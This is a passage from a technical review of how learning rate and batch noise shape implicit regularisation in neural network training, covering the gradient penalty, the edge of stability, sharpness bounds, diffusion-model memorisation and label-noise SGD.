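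When individual gradients differ a lot, the noise part dominates, and the penalty's strength depends on η/b, the learning rate divided by the batch size. Doubling both then leaves the penalty almost unchanged, and a low rate with a tiny batch can carry a stronger penalty than a higher rate with a big one. The dependence on η/b could explain why people get similar test accuracy when they scale the rate with the batch size, and why this scaling fails for very large batches, where the noise part is too small to matter.

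Unlike full-batch gradient descent, SGD can give up some fit for a smaller penalty when the network cannot fit every example. The batch gradients then still differ at the minimum of L, and the penalty can move the solution away from it. If the network can fit every example, all the batch gradients vanish at a perfect fit and the minima of L and L̃ coincide.

The derivation describes the average over all batch orders, not any single run. It also assumes that η times the number of batches per epoch is small, which Smith and colleagues call an extreme approximation. On CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 32, an epoch has about 1,560 steps, so the product is about 24 at η = 2⁻⁶ (about 0.016), the rate that gave their best test accuracy. The theory is a poor guarantee at that rate, so the case for it depends on experiments. Beneventano (2023), in *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement*, relaxed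 the assumptions by allowing the product of the learning rate and the Hessian to be of order 1. He finds that SGD which uses each example once per epoch acts locally like gradient descent with an additional step on a regulariser, and that it follows a different path from both SGD with random resampling and gradient descent with added noise.

### The early experiments

In 2020, Barrett and Dherin tested their predictions by varying the learning rate. They trained five-layer fully connected networks on MNIST at seven rates between 0.0005 and 0.5 and six widths between 50 and 1,600 units. They also trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 at five rates between 0.005 and 0.2. In both experiments, networks trained at higher rates had smaller gradients and better test accuracy. On MNIST, they also lost less accuracy when the researchers added random noise to the trained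 weights.

A run with a higher learning rate may have smaller gradients only because it is further along in training. To check this, Barrett and Dherin compared MNIST networks after the same number of steps, after the same training time ηk, and at the epoch with the best test accuracy. In all three comparisons, higher rates gave a smaller squared gradient relative to the loss. Their main accuracy results use the best epoch, which amounts to early stopping on the test set. They also left out MNIST networks that did not reach 100% training accuracy, either because they diverged or because they trained too slowly. The results fit the theory, but they cannot separate the effect of the penalty from the other effects of changing the learning rate.

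Adding the penalty to the loss explicitly is a better test. Smith and colleagues did so on CIFAR-10 with a Wide-ResNet, a convolutional network with shortcut connections, which they trained without normalisation layers, momentum or learning-rate decay. The penalty was the same average of squared batch gradients, multiplied by λ/4 so that λ is on the same scale as a learning rate. They ran each setting seven times and averaged the best five runs.

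Without the added penalty, the best learning rate for test accuracy (2⁻⁶) was 16 times the best rate for training accuracy (2⁻¹⁰), or 8 times if the latter was 2⁻⁹, as an appendix states. With a penalty of λ = 2⁻⁶ added, 2⁻⁸ was best for both. This is what one would expect if a high rate helps by supplying the penalty, because a network that already has the penalty would gain less from a higher rate.

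They also fixed the learning rate at a low 2⁻⁹ and varied λ. The best λ was 2⁻⁶, the same as the best learning rate in the runs without a penalty, and the training losses were similar. A low rate with a strong added penalty therefore behaved much like a high rate without one.

These runs used weight decay and data augmentation, so they don't show what the penalty does in a network without explicit regularisers. Smith and colleagues left both out in a second set of experiments on Fashion-MNIST, a benchmark of 60,000 training images of clothing in ten classes. The network had three fully connected layers of 4,096 units, and it reached 100% training accuracy unless the learning rate was too large. Varying the learning rate and varying the penalty again had similar effects on test accuracy, but the best λ, 2⁻², was now eight times the best learning rate, 2⁻⁵. A penalty with λ = 2⁻⁴ matched the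 test accuracy of the best learning rate, and a stronger penalty exceeded it. The formula therefore predicted the direction of the effect correctly and its size roughly.

### Many small steps on the same batch

In a second experiment, Smith and colleagues changed the step size but kept the batches the same, taking n small steps at a rate α on each batch before moving on to the next. To first order, this moves the weights as far as a single step at the rate nα, and the noise from choosing batches is the same. An account that treats gradient noise as a temperature set by the rate and the batch size therefore predicts that n small steps will do as well as one large one. The modified loss predicts a weaker penalty for the small steps, because the penalty's strength depends on α, not nα.

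With a larger Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10, trained for 400 epochs at a batch size of 32 and with the rate tuned for each n, test accuracy fell from 93.5% for ordinary SGD to 88.8% for n = 16. The 16-step runs made 16 times as many updates on the same data, so a lack of training does not explain the drop. Accuracy also fell as n increased when the number of updates was the same, and when both the rate and the number of epochs were tuned for each n. The researchers argue that repeating steps lowers the largest α at which training is stable, so the repeated runs cannot use a rate that would give a strong penalty.

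On Fashion-MNIST, repeating the steps did hardly any harm, and networks with different n reached similar test accuracy when they used the same α. This supports the prediction that α is what matters. It also shows that small repeated steps do not generally cause a drop like the 4.7 points on CIFAR-10, which occurred where repetition ruled out the best values of α. Another possible explanation for the CIFAR-10 result is that taking 16 steps in a row on 32 images fits those images at the expense of the others. The modified loss stops at second order, and the terms it leaves out can grow with n.

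### Simulating a high rate with a low one

A run at learning rate η already has a gradient penalty of strength η/4. If that penalty were the only difference between learning rates, adding ((h − η)/4)‖∇L‖² to the loss should make the run behave like one at a higher rate h. It would take more steps, and each step would need more computation because the gradient norm must be differentiated. In experiments by Smith and colleagues, this increased the computation needed for training roughly five to ten times.

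Goldwaser and colleagues ran simulations of this general kind. They found settings where the method works and causes of failure, and they used it to study why lowering the learning rate during training has the effect it does.

In the two-weight model, such a simulation works for η = 0.1 but fails for η = 0.4. Imitating η = 0.1 with a rate of 0.01 requires an added penalty of strength 0.0225. The slow run then ends at a² + b² = 4.44, compared with 4.43 for the real fast run, and reproduces about two-thirds of the change relative to gradient flow. Imitating η = 0.4 requires a strength of 0.0975. The slow run then ends at about 4.40, compared with 3.88 for the real run, and reproduces only about a tenth of the change.

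This happens because the fast run jumps over the valley, as a linear-regression run does when ηλ is above 1, where λ is the curvature. In one dimension, a smooth flow can approach a minimum but never cross it, so no modified loss can describe such a step. On a quadratic loss, the expansion that gives the penalty and its higher-order corrections converges only if ηλ is below 1. At η = 0.4 in the two-weight model, ηλ is between 1.5 and 1.8, and the error changes sign at each step, going from −0.80 to 0.50, −0.38, 0.19 and −0.11. Gradient descent on a quadratic stays stable up to ηλ = 2, so the gradient penalty no longer describes what happens at usable rates between 1/λ and 2/λ.

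An explicit gradient penalty can also be stronger than the one gradient descent adds at any stable learning rate. Barrett and Dherin trained their two-weight model at a tiny rate with a penalty as strong as one from a learning rate of 1, at which gradient descent itself would have diverged. The run ended near the flattest perfect fit. On the ResNet-18, an explicit penalty raised test accuracy by more than 12%, though they describe this as an initial demonstration. Strong gradient regularisation is therefore possible at a low learning rate, but the penalty has to be added explicitly.

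### Later extensions and tests

Momentum makes the penalty stronger than the learning rate suggests. Cattaneo and Shigida (2025) prove in *Modified Loss of Momentum Gradient Descent* that, if the step is small enough, gradient descent with momentum is drawn quickly towards a set of states on which it is exactly plain gradient descent on a modified loss. Matching terms as before gives the size of the penalty to leading order. With a momentum coefficient m, it is

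(η/4) × (1 + m)/(1 − m)² × ‖∇L‖²

Plain gradient descent at the equivalent rate η/(1 − m) has a penalty of only (η/4)/(1 − m) times the squared gradient. Momentum therefore multiplies the penalty by (1 + m)/(1 − m), which is 19 for the common value m = 0.9. Two runs with the same average step length can thus differ in how strongly they are regularised, and a low rate with momentum has a larger penalty than its η alone implies. It is less certain how well this holds at the rates people use, because momentum also makes the expansion less accurate.

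Rudoler and colleagues also measure such a penalty along a training path, using a version of gradient matching. They take the part of each update that the loss gradient does not explain and fit it to the gradient of a candidate penalty, so every step supplies a data point. They apply the method to Barrett and Dherin's formula. In full-batch training, each update equals −η∇L exactly, which leaves no residual to fit, so the updates must be compared with gradient flow instead.

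A stronger penalty is not always better, so the highest rate that still trains is not necessarily the best. Matveev and colleagues found that a higher rate lowers the curvature but enlarges the weights. They also prove that, for diagonal linear networks on a simple regression task, neither small weights nor low curvature alone gives the lowest test error. Smith and colleagues found that test accuracy on CIFAR-10 first rose and then fell as they increased either the rate or the explicit penalty. They caution that the penalty may not help in every model or dataset.

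For rates where the weights oscillate across a valley, *Rod Flow* (2026) describes the centre of the oscillation instead of the weights themselves. Although the weights jump from side to side, their midpoint moves smoothly, by −η times the average of the gradients at the two ends. Backward error analysis works on this smoother motion and gives the midpoint its own correction. In the plain expansion, however, every jump is an error that grows with η, so Smith and colleagues left open how much of the benefit of high rates comes from the penalty and how much from the oscillations.

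## Large steps cannot settle in sharp minima

Gradient descent is unstable at a minimum where the loss curves too steeply for its step size, so it cannot stay there. This instability can rule out some perfect fits, which the gradient penalty cannot do because it is zero at all of them.

### The 2/η threshold

On a quadratic loss with curvature λ, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ, as in linear regression. The distance shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which for positive λ means

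λ < 2/η

At η = 0.1 the curvature limit is 20. If the curvature is 19, each step lands on the other side of the minimum at 90% of the previous distance, so the run converges. If the curvature is 21, each step lands at 110% of the previous distance, and a displacement of 0.001 grows to more than 1 in 73 steps. At η = 0.001 the limit is 2,000, so with a curvature of 21 the run approaches the minimum from one side and covers 2.1% of the remaining distance per step.

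Near a minimum, a network's loss is approximately quadratic, and gradient descent with learning rate η is stable along each eigenvector of the Hessian when the eigenvalue is below 2/η. It can therefore settle there if the largest eigenvalue, the sharpness, is below 2/η, but not if it is above. Mulayoff, Michaeli and Soudry show in *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability* that SGD cannot settle above this limit either, because an SGD step is, on average, a gradient descent step. For SGD, though, a sharpness below 2/η does not guarantee stability.

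Lowering the rate from 0.1 to 0.001 thus loosens a constraint. Every minimum that was stable at the higher rate stays stable, and minima with a sharpness between 20 and 2,000 become stable too. The lower rate does not push training towards these sharper minima, so it makes a difference only if training would head for them anyway.

### Progressive sharpening

Training often heads towards sharp minima. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness tends to rise during full-batch training, which they called progressive sharpening. As Yoo, Song and Yun (2025) summarise the findings in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, gradient descent closely follows gradient flow until the sharpness reaches about 2/η. The sharpness then hovers around that value, and the loss goes up and down from step to step while falling over longer stretches. Cohen and colleagues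 called this regime the edge of stability. In an example from Litman (2026), *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, a three-layer network trains on CIFAR-10 at η = 0.5 and its sharpness levels off near 4, which is 2/η.

Gradient flow has no such limit on sharpness, so it approximates the path of a run with a low learning rate. Suppose the sharpness along gradient flow peaks at 150. A run with η below 2/150, about 0.013, never reaches the threshold of 2/η and stays close to gradient flow throughout, but a run at η = 0.1 has to leave that path when its sharpness reaches 20. Lowering η further below 0.013 only slows training.

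Cohen and colleagues found that sharpness rises more with larger datasets and deeper networks, and less in SGD with small batches, especially at high learning rates. Yoo and colleagues explain the effect of the data using a linear network with one unit per layer. With two layers, the output is v(u·x), where u is a vector of input weights and v is a single output weight. If the layers are balanced, v² at a perfect fit equals the length of the shortest weight vector that fits the data. The output responds to changes in u in proportion to v, so the curvature grows with v². Data that need a longer weight vector therefore lead to a sharper minimum. This length grew as Yoo and colleagues added examples from CIFAR-10, and it helped to predict how much sharpness rose in nonlinear networks.

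### What happens at the threshold

On a true quadratic, a run above the threshold diverges. Networks usually escape this fate because their curvature changes as the weights move.

The escape is easiest to see when a run starts above the threshold. The weights swing wider and wider along the sharpest direction and the loss rises, until the weights reach a flatter region where the run can converge. Lewkowycz and colleagues called this the catapult phase in 2020. The two-weight network does the same if it starts at (2.4, 0.4) with η = 0.4, where the sharpness is about 5.9 and the threshold is 5. Its loss climbs from 0.0008 to 0.30 before the run settles at a sharpness of 3.9. In larger networks, according to Litman, progressive sharpening then brings the sharpness back up to 2/η.

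Damian and colleagues explained in 2023 the mechanism that keeps the sharpness near 2/η, and *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis, 2026) describes it in stages. Let x be the displacement along the steepest direction and y the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η.

At first x is small, and descent on the loss increases the sharpness, so y grows by ηα per step, where α measures the strength of this effect. Once y is positive, each step multiplies x by −(1 + ηy), so the weights jump from side to side and the jumps grow.

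The growing jumps then produce a force that reduces the sharpness. The average loss on the two sides of the valley exceeds the loss at the midpoint by about ½x² times the sharpness, so a region of lower sharpness also has a lower average loss. The gradient therefore gains a part that points towards lower sharpness. Including this part, the change in y per step is

η(α − ½βx²)

where β is the squared length of the gradient of the sharpness. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness starts to fall. Once it is below 2/η, the jumps shrink, sharpening takes over again and the cycle repeats.

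Over many cycles, the run behaves like gradient descent restricted to regions where the sharpness is at most 2/η. Damian and colleagues proved this under assumptions about the loss, including that descent tends to increase sharpness.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues went further in 2025 by deriving central flows, smooth curves that run through the middle of the oscillations. In the simplest case, with one unstable direction, they set x² to 2α/β, which holds the sharpness constant. The motion is then −∇L plus a drift of −(α/β) times the gradient of the sharpness. A low-rate run that never reaches the threshold does not oscillate, so it has no drift and its central flow is just gradient flow.

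### Noise, and rates too low to reach the edge

Most of this evidence comes from training with the full dataset or very large batches, as *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) points out. With smaller batches, the sharpness levels off below 2/η. Liao and colleagues attribute this to gradient noise, which widens the swings and so strengthens the force against sharpness. Their formula for the gap is

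ηβσ²/(4α)

where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise along the steepest direction. Halving the batch size roughly doubles σ², and with it the gap, if α and β stay the same. In tests on CIFAR-10 with three kinds of network, the formula agreed well with the measured gaps. A low rate therefore raises the ceiling on sharpness and also shrinks the gap that noise opens beneath it.

Litman asks why runs reach the threshold at all. A step of length s changes the loss by exactly

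−½s²(2/η − c)

where c is a weighted average of the curvature along the step. The total fall in the loss is limited, so if a run keeps taking sizeable steps for ever, the average c has to approach 2/η. However, this does not force a low-rate run to the edge. A run that converges along gradient flow has a finite sum of squared steps, roughly η times the fall in the loss, and c can then stay close to zero throughout.

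Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, looked for the boundary between the two cases. They trained a small fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 4,096, using ten momentum-type optimisers and learning rates from 10⁻⁷ upwards, spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. At high rates, the final sharpness was inversely proportional to the rate, as the threshold predicts. At lower rates, the runs from all the optimisers overlapped almost perfectly when plotted against training time, with the rate adjusted for momentum. A small convolutional network and a small vision transformer showed the same division.

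The runs at the lowest rates ended less sharp than they started because they had hardly begun to train, so they are not evidence that very low rates find flat minima. At 200,000 steps per run, a plain SGD run at 10⁻⁷ covered a training time of only 0.02, and its loss had barely changed.

### Which examples gain from a high rate

Kwag, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) measured how a high rate at the edge affects individual groups of examples in *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 units to distinguish cars from trucks in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, using full-batch gradient descent, a squared loss and η = 0.01. When the sharpness first reached 200, the threshold at that rate, they split the run into two copies. They left one unchanged and halved the other's rate to 0.005, which raised its threshold to 400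 and let it leave the edge. The copies were identical until the split and were compared at equal training time, so any later difference came from the rate.

The researchers tracked four groups of 50 training images: images typical of their class, images near the boundary between the classes, correctly labelled images that they had pushed far from the class average, and typical images with wrong labels.

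The copy that stayed at the edge of stability fitted the distant images and the wrongly labelled ones faster, while the copy with the halved rate fitted the typical and boundary images faster. So for these images, a high rate was poor protection against memorising wrong labels.

A group benefited from the edge if its combined gradient pointed along the steepest direction and did not fade. When the researchers pushed the distant images by the same amount but in random directions, their gradients no longer reinforced each other and the advantage mostly disappeared. Under cross-entropy, the gradients of the distant images faded once the network classified them confidently, and only the mislabelled images still benefited. Unaltered training images showed a weaker version of the pattern. At the edge, the correlation between an image's distance from its class average and its alignment with the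 steepest direction was 0.39, compared with −0.11 earlier in training.

The trade-off also appeared in other architectures and for other pairs of classes, but it weakened as the number of classes grew. These measurements are training losses on selected groups. Preliminary evidence on new data suggests that what a network gains from training at the edge of stability depends on which examples dominate the steepest direction.

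### From curvature to smooth functions

A cap on sharpness limits the weights, but generalisation depends on the function that the network computes. Mulayoff and colleagues connected the two in 2021 for networks with one input, one hidden layer of ReLU units and a squared loss. Such a network computes a line with kinks. They proved that if SGD can stably converge to a perfect fit f at learning rate η, then

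∫ |f″(x)| g(x) dx ≤ 1/η − ½

For a kinked line, the integral is the sum of the changes in slope at the kinks, each weighted by g(x). The weight depends only on the training inputs. It is large in the middle of the data, small near the edges and zero outside.

The proof combines two inequalities. Many settings of the weights compute the same f, some much sharper than others, but even the flattest has a sharpness of at least 1 + 2∫|f″|g. Stability requires a sharpness of at most 2/η. The theorem assumes that no kink falls exactly on a training point, and a second version without this assumption has an extra error term.

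For many inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, g is about 0.14 at the centre and 0.00017 at x = 0.9. The table shows the largest slope change the bound allows at a single kink.

| Learning rate | Sharpness limit 2/η | Bound 1/η − ½ | Largest kink at x = 0 | Largest kink at x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 2,900 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 9.5 | 68 | 55,000 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 99.5 | 712 | 577,000 |
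| 0.001 | 2,000 | 999.5 | 7,150 | 5.8 million |

Cutting the learning rate tenfold allows kinks about ten times as steep. Near the edge of the data, the bound allows almost anything even at η = 1. The bound limits which functions a run can end at, so a low-rate run may still end at a smooth one. The rate did matter in an experiment by Mulayoff and colleagues, who trained a network until it was close to a minimum and then tripled the learning rate. The loss jumped, and the run ended at a different perfect fit with a smoother function.

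If the labels contain noise, a perfect fit is undesirable. *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, a conference tutorial by Wu, Wang and Fazel (2025), illustrates this with 30 noisy points and an unregularised network of 1,000 hidden units. As the learning rate is lowered from 0.5 to 0.01, the fitted function goes from a few straight pieces to many. The tutorial also presents theorems by Qiao and colleagues (2024), which show that any function passing through all the noisy points must be very sharp, so gradient descent can settle there only at a tiny rate. With a well-chosen rate, the squared error away from the edges of the data falls roughly as n^(−4/5) with n examples, while kernel ridge regression, a standard method with fixed features, cannot do better than n^(−3/4). Raising the rate too far increases the error again, because it leaves the function too simple.

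In this setting the learning rate works much like a smoothing parameter, and lowering it means less smoothing.

### Neural shattering in high dimensions

The guarantee weakens badly when inputs have many dimensions, as real inputs do. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for two-layer ReLU networks with d inputs, the generalisation gap of stable solutions still goes to zero as the number of examples n grows, but in the worst case shrinks no faster than about n^(−2/(d+1)). Halving this quantity takes twice as many examples with one input and about 45 times as many with ten. For the CIFAR-10 training set, n^(−2/(d+1)) is 0.993, which is almost no reduction.

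The cause is what Liang and colleagues call neural shattering. A ReLU unit is active on one side of a flat boundary, and high dimensions offer so many directions for that boundary that it can easily separate one or two training points from the rest. Sharpness averages over all the examples, so a unit that is active on only one adds little to it. With 10,000 examples and η = 0.1, the squared gradient norm of the output on that one example can reach 200,000 before sharpness exceeds its limit of 20. The unit can therefore have huge weights and fit noise in the few points it is active on while the minimum still counts as flat.

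In one of their experiments, training with a large learning rate shattered the data in this way and gave a mean squared error of about 1.105, while an explicit penalty on the squared weights gave about 0.055. This agrees with the theory, in which networks with small weights do not have the same dependence on d. Wu and colleagues add in their tutorial that removing the bias terms also prevents shattering, and that the guarantee depends strongly on the shape of the data distribution. These networks have only two layers, but the results show that a high learning rate cannot always replace an explicit penalty.

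### When a perfect fit means copying

Diffusion models, which generate images and other data, fail if they minimise their training loss exactly, because they then reproduce their training examples. Training adds random noise to the examples and teaches a network to estimate the score, the direction in which a noisy point becomes more probable. A formula gives the score that minimises the loss exactly. *Taking a Big Step* examines whether a large learning rate keeps the network away from this solution.

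The argument follows the one for smooth functions. At a low noise level σ, the ideal score bends abruptly between neighbouring training points, and a weighted measure of this bending grows at least as fast as 1/σ⁴ as σ shrinks. At a stable minimum with a low loss, the same measure can reach only about 1/(2η), where η is the learning rate. From this, the paper proves that SGD cannot settle arbitrarily close to the ideal score if η exceeds a threshold proportional to σ², given one-dimensional data, a two-layer network and a small enough σ.

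However, the guaranteed distance is tiny. It depends on a cap on the output weights, and with the cap the paper suggests, it shrinks as σ²⁰, or by a factor of 10⁻⁴⁰ at σ = 0.01. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the experiments.

They used a two-layer ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units and gave runs with lower learning rates proportionally, or almost proportionally, more epochs. In one experiment, the training set was 20 draws from a one-dimensional normal distribution, and the learning rates ranged from 0.5 down to 0.01, with 30 repetitions. The lower the rate, the closer the learned score came to the ideal one. The same happened with ten-dimensional data. In another experiment, they trained a full diffusion model on ten points in the plane. New samples clustered around those points at a learning rate of 0.05, but at a rate of 2 they spread out and looked more like the true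 distribution.

The choice of data partly explains this success. In the limit of strong smoothing, the network can represent only a linear score, which generates a normal distribution. The true distribution was also normal, so oversmoothing could do little harm. The paper warns that a larger learning rate does not necessarily improve the quality of what a model generates.

Marion and Wu, who also worked on that paper, later ran a more realistic test in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026). They trained image-generating networks on between 2,048 and 16,384 CIFAR-10 images, using Adam at four rates from 0.00001 to 0.0004. Higher rates delayed memorisation, measured in training time, and improved the best image quality reached before it began. But this benefit appeared during training, while the stability argument concerns where training ends. Once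 memorisation had started, the rate made little difference.

Marion and Wu argue that large diffusion models rarely copy their training data because training stops early. The time to memorisation grows in proportion to the number of training examples, so with a large dataset training ends long before that point. If they are right, a low learning rate with a fixed number of steps can also prevent copying, simply because the run ends before the model memorises its data.

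### Do flat minima generalise better?

People who favour high learning rates often assume that flat minima generalise better, an idea that goes back at least to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in 1997. A common way to justify it is to treat the test loss as a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. If the minimum moves by 0.1 along the direction of greatest curvature, the loss at the trained weights rises by ½λ(0.1)², where λ is the sharpness. The rise is 0.1 when λ is 20 and 10 when λ is 2,000.

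Dinh and colleagues objected in 2017 that sharpness alone cannot determine generalisation. In a ReLU network, one can multiply all the weights into a hidden unit by 10 and divide the weights out of it by 10. The output stays the same for every input, but the curvature with respect to the outgoing weights becomes 100 times as large. Any network that generalises well can therefore be made as sharp as one likes without changing its outputs.

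The objection applies only to high sharpness, because rescaling can make any function look sharp but cannot make every function look flat. The bound of Mulayoff and colleagues relies on this, since it concerns the flattest set of weights that computes a given function. In their setting, low sharpness therefore guarantees some smoothness, while high sharpness is little evidence either way.

Flatness can also single out the correct solution. The tutorial by Wu and colleagues describes a result by Ding and colleagues (2024) on recovering a d × d matrix of rank r from random measurements, using a product of two matrices. Once the number of measurements exceeds a constant multiple of rd, every minimum with the smallest possible total curvature gives the true matrix. For d = 100 and r = 2, rd is 200, while the matrix has 10,000 unknown entries. But the theorem applies only to the flattest minima,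 and a high learning rate excludes only minima that are sharper than its limit.

In diagonal linear networks, flatness favours sparse solutions less as depth grows. With k layers, the flattest perfect fits minimise a weighted sum of the coefficients' absolute values raised to the power 2 − 2/k. At two layers the power is 1, which favours sparse solutions, as the ℓ1 norm does. At ten layers it is 1.8, close to the ℓ2 norm, and the flattest fit recovers sparse signals poorly. Weight decay has the opposite effect in these networks, favouring sparser solutions as depth grows.

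With cross-entropy loss, a network that has memorised its training set can become very flat just by growing more confident, and the 2/η limit then no longer excludes it. The curvature of the loss with respect to the margin is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. This falls from 0.0066 at a margin of 5 to 0.00005 at a margin of 10. In 2025, Qiao and Wang constructed networks that fit every training label and are arbitrarily flat.

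*Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) argues that the sharpness of a single solution may be the wrong quantity to measure, because weights trained at the edge of stability do not settle at one point. It bounds the worst-case generalisation error using the fractal dimension of the set the weights end up moving within.

One reply to the rescaling objection is to measure sharpness relative to the size of each weight, so that rescaling no longer changes it. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested such measures in 2023 on networks including transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet and fine-tuned pre-trained models. Sharpness correlated poorly with test performance but did correlate with training settings such as the learning rate. Those settings were associated with better results in some setups and worse results in others. In several cases, sharper networks made fewer errors on data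 from a different distribution. One would expect these results if the learning rate largely determines sharpness but also affects accuracy in other ways.

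## Gradient noise and the order in which patterns are learned

Training on small batches adds random noise to every step, and a lower learning rate reduces the effect of that noise on the weights. If the noise helps a network to generalise, a low rate weakens that benefit.

### Why the noise depends on η/b

Take a single weight, and let s² be the variance of its gradient from one training example to the next. Averaging over a batch of b examples reduces this variance to s²/b. The update multiplies the gradient by η, so each step adds a random displacement with variance η²s²/b. A training time of t takes t/η steps. If the displacements are independent, their variances add up to

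(t/η) × η²s²/b = t × ηs²/b

Cutting the learning rate η tenfold makes the variance of the noise in each step a hundred times smaller, but the run needs ten times as many steps to cover the same training time, so the total variance falls tenfold. At equal training time, the total variance is proportional to η/b, where b is the batch size. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, review the usual form of this result, which treats SGD as gradient flow plus random motion.

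Near a minimum with curvature λ, the gradient pulls the weight back while the noise pushes it about. The two balance when the variance of the weight is

ηs² / (bλ(2 − ηλ))

With a per-example gradient variance of s² = 1, curvature λ = 1 and batch size b = 100, the weight is typically 0.023 from the minimum at a learning rate of η = 0.1 and 0.007 from it at η = 0.01.

### Drift along the perfect fits

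This wandering can move the weights systematically as well as blur them. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, studied SGD with a squared loss and label noise, where every step adds fresh random noise to the correct output. They found that SGD can stay at a perfect fit only if small moves to other perfect fits do not lower the squared gradient norm of the network's output, averaged over the training examples. At a perfect fit, this average is proportional to the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions, so the noise drives the weights towards flatter fits.

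In the two-weight network, as before, each finite step shrinks the difference between the squared weights by a share η²e², where e is the error, and so leads towards flatter fits. Without label noise, e goes to zero and the shrinking stops. Label noise of variance σ² keeps the average of e² at σ² or more, so the difference goes on shrinking long after the network has fitted its example. Shrinking it to about a third takes roughly 1/(η²σ²) steps. For σ = 0.5, that is 400 steps at η = 0.1 and 40,000 at η = 0.01. Even at equal training time, the run at η = 0.01 has covered only a tenth of the drift.

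The experiments of Blanc and colleagues show the same two timescales. In one, they tried to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements, starting from the identity matrix. The training error quickly fell to zero with or without label noise. The test error also fell to zero with label noise, after a delay proportional to 1/η², but stayed high without it. They also fitted a curve through 12 points with a two-layer ReLU network, and the curve's length was about 5.2 without label noise and 4.3 with it.

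Their proof covers only tiny movements at small rates. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended the result to larger movements and to rates up to just below the stability limit. They prove that a run that starts near a perfect fit comes close to a stationary point of

L + (ησ²/b) R

where R penalises curvature. The penalty comes from the wandering described above. With label noise, the gradient variance s² in a direction of curvature λ is σ²λ, so at low rates the weights wander with a variance of about ησ²/(2b) in every direction that the data constrain. Wandering with this variance raises the average loss by ησ²λ/(4b) in each direction. The rise is smaller where the valley is flatter, so on average the gradient pushes the weights that way. As η goes to zero, R becomes a quarter of the Hessian's trace.

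At higher rates the steepest directions cost more than this. The exact penalty in R for an eigenvalue λ is

−(1/2η) ln(1 − ηλ/2)

Lowering η from 0.1 to 0.01 weakens the whole penalty (ησ²/b times this expression) by a factor of 10.5 for an eigenvalue of 2 and by a factor of 24 for an eigenvalue of 18, which is just below the limit of 20 at η = 0.1.

These theorems don't quite describe a network without explicit regularisers, because someone has to add the label noise on purpose. Damian and colleagues point out that SGD with ordinary batch noise stays stuck if it starts at a solution that fits the training data perfectly but generalises poorly. Blanc and colleagues suggest that data that a network cannot easily fit might have the same effect as label noise, since adding ±δ to a label is the same as training on two copies of the example with conflicting labels.

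### Batch noise fades as the loss falls

Ordinary batch noise resembles label noise while the training loss is still high. With a squared loss, the gradient from one example is its error multiplied by the gradient of the network's output. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2023) shows that an SGD step is exactly a full-batch step with random noise on the labels, and that the variance of this noise is proportional to the training loss. A low-rate run that fits its data quickly therefore has little noise, because η/b is small and the loss soon becomes small too.

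A large learning rate can keep the loss from settling at its minimum. Suppose that a model outputs θ² and the target is 1, with loss ¼(θ² − 1)². The curvature at θ = 1 is 2, so gradient descent is unstable there when the learning rate η is above 1. At η = 1.1, θ ends up alternating between about 0.81 and 1.12. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that SGD on a version of this model with random inputs also keeps jumping from side to side, with a loss that stays between two fixed levels. The noise persists until the learning rate is lowered.

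Earlier theory shows that in diagonal linear networks, noise of constant strength shrinks the coefficients that the sparsest solution does not need. Lowering the learning rate afterwards lets training converge to that solution. Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture that something similar happens in larger networks. When they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its test error ranged from 12% to 35% depending on the learning rate and its schedule, and longer phases at a high rate helped even though the training loss had stopped falling. These runs used weight decay, so the noise was not the only regulariser.

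### Two kinds of pattern

In *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate*, Li, Wei and Ma (2020) propose that the noise plays a different role by changing the order in which a network learns patterns. They argue that this order determines how many examples the network learns each pattern from.

Their argument starts from data with two kinds of pattern. A simple linear rule fits the first kind, the linear pattern, but the inputs are high-dimensional and noisy, so finding the right rule takes many examples. The second kind, the memorisable pattern, consists of three directions that lie close together, where the middle one belongs to one class and the outer two to the other. No linear rule separates the two classes, so this pattern is harder to fit, but it varies so little that a network can memorise it from a few examples. In the informal version of the theorem,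 20% of the training examples contain only the linear pattern, 20% only the memorisable one, and 60% both.

The next premise is that noise prevents the network from learning the memorisable pattern. To separate three such close directions, a network needs particular ReLU units to be on for some of them and off for others. At a high learning rate, the noise keeps switching units on and off, so the network cannot keep this arrangement. It can still learn the linear pattern from all the examples that contain it, 80% of the total. When the rate drops, the noise falls, and the network memorises the other pattern from the remaining 20%. The units hardly change after the drop, so the network keeps what it learned earlier.

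A network trained with a low learning rate from the start can memorise straight away. In the 60% of examples that contain both patterns, the memorisable one is then enough to get the answer right. Once the network classifies these examples confidently, their gradients almost vanish, so it has to learn the linear pattern from the 20% of examples that contain only that pattern.

The last premise is that the low-rate network has too few examples from which to learn the linear pattern. In the formal theorem, it effectively learns this pattern from at most half as many examples as the pattern has dimensions. It fits those examples with a poor margin and misclassifies a constant fraction of new ones that contain only the linear pattern. Both networks fit the training data, but the high-rate network has a lower error on new examples, by a factor that grows with the amount of data per dimension.

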